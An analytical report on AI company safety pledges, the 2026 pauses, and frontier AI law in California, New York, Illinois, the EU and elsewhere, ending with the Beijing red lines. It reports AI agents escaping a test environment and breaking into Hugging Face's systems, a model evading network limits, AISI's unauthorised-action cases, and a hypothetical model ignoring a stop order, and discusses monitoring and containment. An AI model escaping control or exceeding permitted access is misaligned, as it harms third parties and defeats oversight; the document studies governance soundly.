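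Competition for government contracts gives companies a stronger reason to abandon their commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026 and began to seek defence partnerships. Anthropic kept two limits, on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It refused a Pentagon demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract as a result. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes keep a commitment even when doing so loses it business.

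The same case shows how little a company may know about whether a customer respects its limits. Asked about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. He still maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision.

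### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels, with required safeguards for each level of capability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's scaling outran its ability to follow its safety procedures.

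Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this pledge with narrower promises to delay that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's new document also provides for a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports.

Besides citing the collective action problem of pausing alone, Anthropic (2026) argued in its announcement that the rewrite drew on more than two years' experience and would keep what had worked while making the company's decisions more transparent. The rewrite does add transparency, because the Risk Reports give outsiders regular information that a promise to pause would not provide by itself.

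*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change published the same day, points out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But it concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", making commitments it could not later abandon.

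Readers disagreed about what the company's supporters had led people to expect. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes an older text describing commitments of the form "if a model has this capability, these safeguards must be in place", which adds that developers will delay "if needed". The commenter grants that this doesn't explicitly promise a unilateral pause, but finds it odd to infer an exception for cases where rivals don't pause. Both sides can cite the older text, because it also warned that such commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone.

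Others had never believed the pledge, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies. He wrote that he would "probably feel pretty betrayed right now" if he had trusted the policy even slightly, according to a comment thread under a post by thezvi. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers want Anthropic to restore the pledge, and call the industry's retreat from such pledges a "moving goalpost".

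The defenders are right that Anthropic broke no rule, since the policy allowed for its own revision. But this defence makes the original pledge look weaker than most readers thought. A promise to pause is useful mainly when rivals are not pausing, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue. If Anthropic always meant to reconsider in that case, the pledge gave little protection when it mattered most. Its real value was perhaps as a model for others. GovAI notes that company frameworks like this served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

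### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's April 2025 framework reserves its Critical level for the most dangerous models. If a model reaches that level for cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet written this standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

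OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gave the first public warning about Astra on 7 August 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a broader slowdown alongside the planned changes to the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model with that label. OpenAI also said there that it judged its safeguards good enough to release the model.

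OpenAI's definition of "Critical" in these posts closely matches the one in the April 2025 framework, so that version presumably still applied. The table compares its requirements with what the company reported doing:

| What the framework required or expected | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard for safeguards | Paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls, and continued work that did |
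| Reduce the risk sufficiently during development | Isolated Astra's training and testing more strictly, and monitored all its use of tools |
| Reduce the risk sufficiently before release | Delayed parts of the release, strengthened safeguards, and planned to limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first |
| Update the framework before any model becomes Critical | Announced a rewrite after the first warning, with no new version apparent by early December |

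OpenAI therefore achieved much of what the framework was meant to achieve. It spent weeks on extra protection before releasing a model it could have sold sooner, and it published the unwelcome finding about its own product. But the 2025 text suggested that development would stop completely while the company wrote its Critical standard. OpenAI instead stopped some of the work and decided for itself which controls were strict enough for the rest.

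A defender could say that the duty to halt began only on 1 September, when OpenAI confirmed the level, and that the necessary controls existed by then. This reading fits the words of the rule, but it also lets a company keep training during the weeks it spends deciding whether its model is Critical. The framework's weaker rule for that period requires additional safeguards for any model that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, and OpenAI did add safeguards after its August warning.

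The decision to release Astra is harder to assess, because the framework doesn't define "sufficiently". OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in its jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In a separate test of whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of doing its task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of cases and Astra in none. These are large improvements on tests that OpenAI designed and ran. The company also has classifiers that may catch requests the model fails to refuse. But it hadn't published a score that Astra had to reach, so outsiders cannot tell what result would have stopped the release.

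OpenAI's leaders can also reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The status of the staff who do the underlying work is unclear. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, weeks before the Astra finding. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### What the frameworks missed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's framework covered the risk of models acting against their developers' wishes, but for a model at the High cyber level, it required safeguards against such behaviour only before large-scale internal deployment. The agents were still being tested, so this requirement did not yet apply.

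OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. It focused on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and OpenAI acknowledged that it did not cover every training run or test in which models used tools. The company later concluded that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in. If that is correct, OpenAI already had the technology to prevent it but had not applied that technology to its own research.

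OpenAI then replayed the recorded activity with a broader monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had reached Hugging Face's systems. A replay is an easier test than a new attack because the engineers know what to look for.

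On 20 September, OpenAI again failed to contain a model. The model, which was in training, got past the company's network restrictions and reached the live internet. This time OpenAI noticed quickly. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later.

OpenAI has since made its rules for research much stricter. Its September post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which models act as agents. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes a central system that can cut off such a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision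 to stop it.

These measures go well beyond the 2025 framework but may not be enough. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, an October post, reports that the models it used to attack its own defences found escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet, among other weaknesses. It is better for OpenAI to find these weaknesses than for a misbehaving model to use them, but they suggest that containment alone is still unreliable.

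ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, including the one at Hugging Face. Bonta blames a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety. These are allegations, and a court may disagree.

### Pauses that no promise required

In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind also expressed support. The Future of Life Institute observed that every such statement depended on rivals in several countries stopping at the same time under verifiable terms, and that no company had committed to go first. Yet OpenAI slowed down on its own within weeks, and Anthropic announced a delay in November:

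| What the company held back | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face break-in and early signs that Astra might be Critical | Two weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI: its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | The same concerns | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet on 20 September | 11 days |
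| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More time needed to meet the company's safety standards | Still on hold on 18 November |
| Anthropic: initial training of its next model | No particular incident, but a wish for better security and alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's disclosures, gives the length of the September stop. OpenAI's post of 18 November reports the hold on GPT-6.1 Astra. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, covers the Anthropic delay.

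All of these pauses were partial. During the summer, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and any Astra work that met its new controls. Anthropic postponed only the first stage of training for one model. Even so, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of the computation it monitored, and reported "great cost and delays" to its research. It later described the suspension of training as a competitive sacrifice made without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report from Greece.

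Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, which had examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that rate continued, losing six weeks of progress would be equivalent to losing about twelve weeks at the earlier rate. The actual loss is probably smaller, since Anthropic can still improve its existing models and prepare the next one.

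Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and they rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, according to WPXI. One day's trading is weak evidence, because many things affect a new stock's price, but it counts against the idea that caution always lowers a company's share price.

Outsiders know about these pauses mainly because the companies announced them. The Hugging Face break-in had an outside victim, so outsiders could investigate it more easily than they could confirm that a training run had stopped. Each company that paused also decided when it had done enough to resume. Anthropic, for example, says it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied by January.

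Outside checks on these commitments may improve. Under agreements that ITPro describes, OpenAI is giving four organisations access to its internal models and systems, as it promised in the White House Accord. Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. Transluce will examine the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. With this access, evaluators could probably tell whether a run had stopped and whether the safeguards had improved before it resumed. But the agreements are for assessment, and OpenAI still decides whether to stop or restart training.

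### Promises that their author can rewrite

Rewriting a safety commitment is not in itself a sign of bad faith, because a rewrite can also make the rules stricter. OpenAI tightened its rules within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, probably faster than a legislature could have, and the new rules cover research that the old framework had largely left out. Some early promises also deserved revision, because companies wrote them before anyone knew how to measure the capabilities they covered.

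The promises to halt became less firm as they became more relevant. Anthropic removed its pledge once a pause would have put it at a disadvantage. OpenAI left its Critical standard unwritten until it had a model that might need one, then chose the controls while that model was in development. Neither company ignored the danger, but their earlier commitments did not bind them when the time came to apply them. The written frameworks were also a poor guide to the pauses of 2026, most of which followed incidents rather than a published threshold.

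The pauses were also fairly short. Most lasted between 11 days and a few weeks, and a company can usually pause that long without dropping out of the leading group. OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra for longer, but it had already cleared the earlier Astra model for release. It remains unknown what a company would do if making a model safe took a year and its rivals carried on, although the old pledges were supposed to settle this in advance.

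Amodei no longer thinks that companies can solve this problem alone. In September 2026, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed independent evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination between companies and governments, and international cooperation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported it. Critics objected that tighter regulation could restrict competition and give established companies more influence over the industry's standards. They are right to question the leading companies' motives, since those companies can best afford to comply, but a rule that benefits its sponsors can still reduce risk.

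In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) goes further than in the first part, arguing that the danger of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. He still considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic voluntarily made a similar commitment in 2023 and dropped it in February.

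This is consistent with Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pledge, since a law would apply to its competitors too. Amodei proposes that all developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, but Anthropic itself has so far adopted only a voluntary wait of 14 days.

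## What do governments require, and where do their rules differ?

Most laws on frontier AI require developers to publish safety rules, follow them and report serious accidents. They rarely forbid companies to build particular models. Amodei's proposal to block unsafe models by law would therefore go further than current US or EU law, although EU officials can already order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market.

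### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a more ambitious bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety and reports that Newsom called it a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois have since followed its approach closely.

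According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are developers of such models that had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

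A company that publishes a framework and then ignores it breaks the law, but the state does not set the thresholds. A company can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, and it did not prevent the change.

California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Information that people could easily find elsewhere doesn't count as help. New York and Illinois use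 the same definition almost word for word.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the first version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. It also banned large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been the closest thing to a red line in any of the three states. Legislators then amended the act to bring it closer to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no longer contains the deployment ban and takes effect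 on 1 January 2027.

New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Pozza, Scott and White highlight the deadline for reporting an incident, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. New York's law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers. The office can write further rules on reporting and publication, so New York's requirements may grow without a new statute.

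The third law is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to the Springfield Business Journal, and most of it applies from the start of 2027. A year later, every large developer must also have a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company, can read the unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law, and reports any material departure from the law's requirements. The company then has 30 days to publish the report with appropriate redactions.

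These audits could supply much of the evidence that was missing in 2026, when outsiders mostly had to take companies' word for what they had paused and protected. An auditor could establish whether a company followed its own framework. The law does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework was strict enough, so a vague framework will still be easy to comply with.

### The federal government

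Congress had not passed a comparable law when Pritzker signed the Illinois act, and he complained that many in Washington were "captive to special interests". The White House has tried to restrain the states without replacing their rules. According to IAPP, an executive order of December 2025 seeks to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding. But an executive order cannot overturn a state statute, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. New York and Illinois enacted their laws after the order, and California has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents.

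President Trump and technology executives signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. It has had some effect, since OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators carry out one of the Accord's promises. But the Accord is voluntary, so a company that broke a promise would not face a penalty like those in the state laws.

The three states could accept a federal standard in place of some or all of their own rules. California and New York may let a developer meet a federal rule on incident reporting instead of their own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. The federal standard can be a guidance document. Once a state has designated it and a developer has opted for it, failing to follow the guidance violates state law, even if the federal government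 issued it only as advice.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) identifies the central provision as Article 55, which requires developers to test these models adversarially, by attacking them to find out how they fail. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

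A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in detail how to do this. Its Safety and Security chapter covers risks including major accidents, loss of control and help with CBRN weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code that summer. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, objecting that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

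Meta must still obey the act and can show compliance by other means. Signing the Code doesn't guarantee compliance. Developers may rely on the Code as evidence, but Schwab and colleagues point out that only an official harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. In 2026 the EU also gave up the Commission's power to extend a code to companies that had not signed it.

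The Code requires signatories not to proceed with a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable. This resembles the promise to halt in the Seoul commitments and has the same weakness, because each company defines what it will accept. But a regulator now supervises compliance with the Code. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, evaluate its model, and require it to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

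It is unclear whether the Commission will use these powers against an American company. Schwab and colleagues cite Anton Leicht, a critic who argues that repeated delays have weakened the AI Act and that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. Even so, of the eleven jurisdictions in their study that have a body for evaluating AI models, only the EU has one that can act on what it finds.

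### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

Of the jurisdictions in that study, only South Korea and the EU have written binding duties for providers of general-purpose AI. South Korea's Framework Act of 2025 and a 2026 decree set a training-compute threshold and require companies to assess and manage risks. They do not name any catastrophic risk, such as biological weapons, and create no channel for reporting serious incidents. In the summer of 2026, the government was consulting on a further rule that might partly fill this gap for the most powerful models.

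China's best-known rules on generative AI, the interim measures of 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities. The measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. This exemption matters for frontier AI because the incidents at OpenAI in 2026 occurred during training and testing. The rules in California, New York and Illinois all cover internal use.

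The United Kingdom had no frontier AI law in September 2026. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, but companies decide which models to submit. In July 2026 the institute reported nineteen cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. It can publish such findings, but it has no statutory mandate and cannot make a developer change a model.

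### One accident under four sets of rules

Suppose a US developer has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the American compute threshold and thirty times the European one. Its revenue last year was $2 billion, four times the threshold for a "large" frontier developer. The company offers the model in California, New York, Illinois and the EU, and it has signed the Code of Practice. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, it learns of an incident in Germany that no longer poses any danger. The model ignored an order to stop while running a customer's automated laboratory, and a technician died.

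All three states class "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" as a critical safety incident and require developers to report any such incident involving their models. None of the laws makes an exception for accidents abroad. New York's law applies as long as the model was developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The EU requires a report "without undue delay", and the Code gives its signatories at most ten days after a death.

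New York's maximum fines come from its statute, and the EU's come from Article 101 of the AI Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the Illinois figures, and Longterm Wiki's *SB 53* gives California's.

| | Report due by | Recipient | Maximum fine for failing to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 4 March, 9 a.m. (72 hours) | New AI office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
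| Illinois | 4 March, 9 a.m. (72 hours) | State emergency management agency and Attorney General | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| European Union | Without undue delay; 11 March under the Code (10 days) | EU AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover, here $60 million |
| California | 16 March (15 days) | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million |

All three state laws would require the company to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if the model still posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The South Korean and British governments could not demand a report under any AI law.

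A company with $2 billion in annual revenue could owe the three states $3 million in total, or 0.15% of its revenue, if it reported to nobody and had never broken these laws before. The EU could fine it twenty times as much. The gap widens as a company grows, because only the European fine depends on revenue. At a revenue of $20 billion, the EU could fine the company $600 million, while the states' total would still be $3 million. The state fines are too small to deter a large developer by themselves, though a lawsuit by a state attorney general also brings publicity and legal costs.

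Small changes to the example would change the result. If the company had used 5 × 10^25 operations, the EU's law would still cover the accident, but none of the three state laws would. If its revenue had been $400 million, it would still have to report the death in all three states, but New York could not fine it for failing to report, because the state's penalties for that apply only to large developers.

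The most important change would be for the technician to escape unhurt, because a loss of control without an injury is not reportable in the three states unless it meets another part of the definition. One part covers catastrophic harm, and another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Without injuries or enormous damage, even a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would have to meet this demanding deception standard to be reportable.

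Under these provisions, the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied even the most dangerous model, its developer would have no duty to report the theft until somebody was hurt, when the report would be too late to be much use. The EU's Code treats the theft of weights as a serious incident in its own right and gives signatories five days to report it.

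### What existing laws prohibit

Most outright bans on AI concern particular uses. The best known are in Article 5 of the EU AI Act. It prohibits social scoring, and it bars companies from scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases and from using biometric data to infer people's political opinions. With some exceptions, it also bans the police from using live biometric surveillance to identify people in public places. Violations can bring fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for neglecting the duties on general-purpose models.

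Schwab and colleagues studied how common such bans are in countries that do not host a frontier developer, which they call "AI middle-powers". Their sample comprises the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, official guidance, strategies and bills for provisions on general-purpose AI and sorted them into four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous conduct, and reporting serious incidents. If a complete search found nothing in an area, they recorded that absence as a finding. Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

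The study found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 targeted a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. About half of the use prohibitions were in binding law, compared with a fifth, or around five, of the capability prohibitions. No prohibition specified the level of capability at which it took effect. Regulators would therefore struggle to enforce even the existing capability bans before release, although early enforcement is supposed to be the main advantage of such bans.

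Fewer than half of the prohibitions concern the most severe risks. According to the organisers of the *Global Call*, participants in their workshops agreed on six areas for red lines: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, help with CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and lethal autonomous weapons. Only 43% of the prohibitions fall into these areas. Only one concerns CBRN weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities. The share rises to 54% under the broader list from the Athens Roundtable, a 2025 expert meeting, mainly because that list includes human rights and so covers many of the EU's bans on surveillance.

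These figures understate how much the law forbids. The study left out defence and national security, where states may have unpublished rules, so it could not count bans on autonomous weapons. It also left out most laws that don't mention AI. Making a biological weapon, for example, is generally a crime whether or not a chatbot helped. But such laws mostly punish the person who makes or uses the weapon, rather than the developer of a model that could help, so the study's finding that hardly any jurisdiction prohibits such a model still stands.

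Loss of control is the severe risk that appears most often, but each jurisdiction approaches it differently. The United Arab Emirates' ethics guidelines say AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. New South Wales, an Australian state, limits self-replication and asks for emergency stop switches. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions, and the EU's Code relies on its duty not to proceed. These four approaches have no common threshold that diplomats could reuse in an international agreement.

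Many of the prohibitions would also be hard to enforce, because 56% don't say who is supposed to detect a violation. The problem is most common among absolute bans, 27 of 39 of which name no way of detecting a breach. This is mainly because absolute bans tend to appear in criminal laws and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or damage to the offender's reputation. Conditional bans more often belong to a regulatory system that already has inspectors.

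### Similar forms, different force

Schwab and colleagues put most weight on a different result, that jurisdictions "converge on form, but diverge on force". Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of the four areas, so most governments have noticed the same problems. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and only the EU has binding, economy-wide rules in all four areas. South Africa has no provisions in any area, and Chile and Nigeria have only bills.

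Model testing is the clearest example. The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluation, of which six are binding and only two of those apply to the company that built the model. Ninety of the 136 allow or require the organisation to assess itself. Most provisions that call for safety tests do not define a failing result. Only two documents in the sample, the EU's Code and a British description of test methods, call for human uplift testing, which measures how much more a person can do with the model than without it. This is the most direct test of whether a model would help somebody make a weapon.

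According to the study's summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires model developers to conduct evaluations, but its detailed findings include such a requirement in South Korea. This inconsistency concerns a single provision and does not change the overall pattern of regulation.

Counting binding laws can also mislead. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan has no binding provisions in the study's main table, but its guidelines may influence companies more than an unenforced statute would elsewhere. The comparison also somewhat favours the EU, because the researchers based their framework partly on the AI Act. They acknowledge this, and that their sample does not represent the whole world. Even so, the difference in legal force is too large for these problems to explain. Within the sample, for example, only EU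 law currently requires developers to report serious AI incidents.

### How much fragmentation is there, and does it matter?

The claim that AI rules are fragmented is weakest for California, New York and Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' laws "substantially harmonized" and argues that together they already amount to a national compliance standard, because developers will offer their most advanced models in all three states and across the country. The laws' shared definitions support this view. A lawyer who has determined whether an accident is a critical safety incident under California's law has mostly answered the question for New York and Illinois.

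Duplicated work is a real but modest burden. The developer in the example would send the same facts to five recipients by three deadlines, but it could meet the earliest deadline everywhere. New York and Illinois also require separate disclosure statements. Illinois charges a fee, and New York charges a share of the new office's costs. These requirements seem unlikely to affect whether a company with revenue above $500 million can develop a model. Small companies below the compute threshold have no duties under these laws.

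Europe causes more duplication because its legal categories differ. According to research that Schwab and colleagues cite, California's "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct counterparts in EU law. A company therefore has to analyze the same event twice. One way to avoid this is for a government to accept compliance with another's rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill, did so in the version introduced in February 2026. A developer that agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements would have satisfied the bill's own requirements for a published safety protocol and transparency report. In return, the developer would not have been liable for critical harms unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly.

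Frontier AI laws depend largely on where a company offers its model. Opponents of strict local rules often warn that companies will relocate, but this argument is weaker for frontier AI than for factories. A developer that moved from New York to Texas would still have to obey New York's law to serve customers there, and one with no European office would still have to obey the AI Act to sell in Europe. The more realistic danger is that a company will delay a European release, or use its most powerful model only internally, where EU rules are less likely to apply.

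It is less clear whether strict rules spread from one market to others. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views. In one, companies can easily write detailed safety documents for Europe and thin ones elsewhere, since the expensive part, the model, stays the same. In the other, the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and making a less safe version for other markets would cost more than it saved. Each view can be right about some duties. A developer can limit a report to Europe, but if it trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, it will probably sell that model everywhere.

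Differences between laws have some advantages. Illinois can try compulsory audits before other states decide whether to copy them. If the audits turn out to be expensive formalities, the mistake will have affected one state's law rather than a national or international one. Overlap also protects somewhat against delay. In the example, officials in New York and Illinois should know about the death at least twelve days before California's deadline, and they could pass the information on. Overlap protects less against a legal challenge, because laws this similar may fail for the same reason.

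Harmonisation has also weakened some rules. When New York aligned its law with California's, it cut its maximum penalties by 90% and dropped its ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models. All three states' laws also share the gap concerning stolen weights. A single law would have reduced the paperwork further but kept that gap, so uniform rules are an improvement only if the rules themselves are right.

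A developer can fairly easily comply with the rules in California, New York, Illinois and the EU at the same time, but in most other countries it has no binding duty to test a model or report an accident. Missing duties are therefore a stronger ground for complaint than conflicting ones. An attacker can exploit a poorly protected model wherever its developer is based, so weak rules in one jurisdiction also put people in stricter ones at risk.

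Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many gaps in their own laws before they agree internationally on which capabilities to prohibit. For instance, California, New York and Illinois could require developers to report stolen model weights even if the theft has not yet hurt anyone.

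## What would an international red line prohibit?

People who propose international red lines for AI mostly agree on the subjects, such as weapons of mass destruction and systems that escape human control, but much less on what exactly to forbid. The idea of red lines comes partly from arms control. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines treat some risks as intolerable, so states prohibit them rather than manage them. To do the same for AI, governments would have to choose and define the particular uses, behaviours or capabilities to prohibit.

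### The Beijing statement

On 10 and 11 March 2024, AI researchers from China and the West met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The signatories of their statement included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that governance specialists also took part, including Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto.

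The text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), has five lines:

- Replication and improvement: AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve and help. This covers exact copies and also new systems that are at least as able.
- Power seeking: AI systems should not act to increase their own power and influence unduly.
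- Weapons: AI systems should not make anyone substantially better at designing weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- Cyberattacks: AI systems should not be able to carry out cyberattacks on their own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- Deception: AI systems should not be able to consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they can or will cross the other four lines.

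Three of the five red lines limit what a system is "able to" do, which makes them capability rules. The power-seeking line limits actions instead. The weapons line is harder to classify because it concerns the effect on human users. A model that knew how to design a weapon but reliably refused to help might comply. The deception line supports the other four, because tests for them are of little use if the model can fool the testers.

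The words "and assistance" make the first line stricter than it looks. An AI system that designed its own successor with a manager's approval but no human help would violate it. A company that automated most of its AI research could therefore cross the line even if no model escaped.

The cyberattack line may already be out of date. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks just over 10% of the time in early 2024. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks needing more than ten years of human experience. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend. By September, OpenAI had rated Astra Critical for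 cybersecurity, and a model at that level could presumably cause serious financial losses on its own. A treaty that copied the Beijing wording today would probably outlaw Astra, however good its safeguards.

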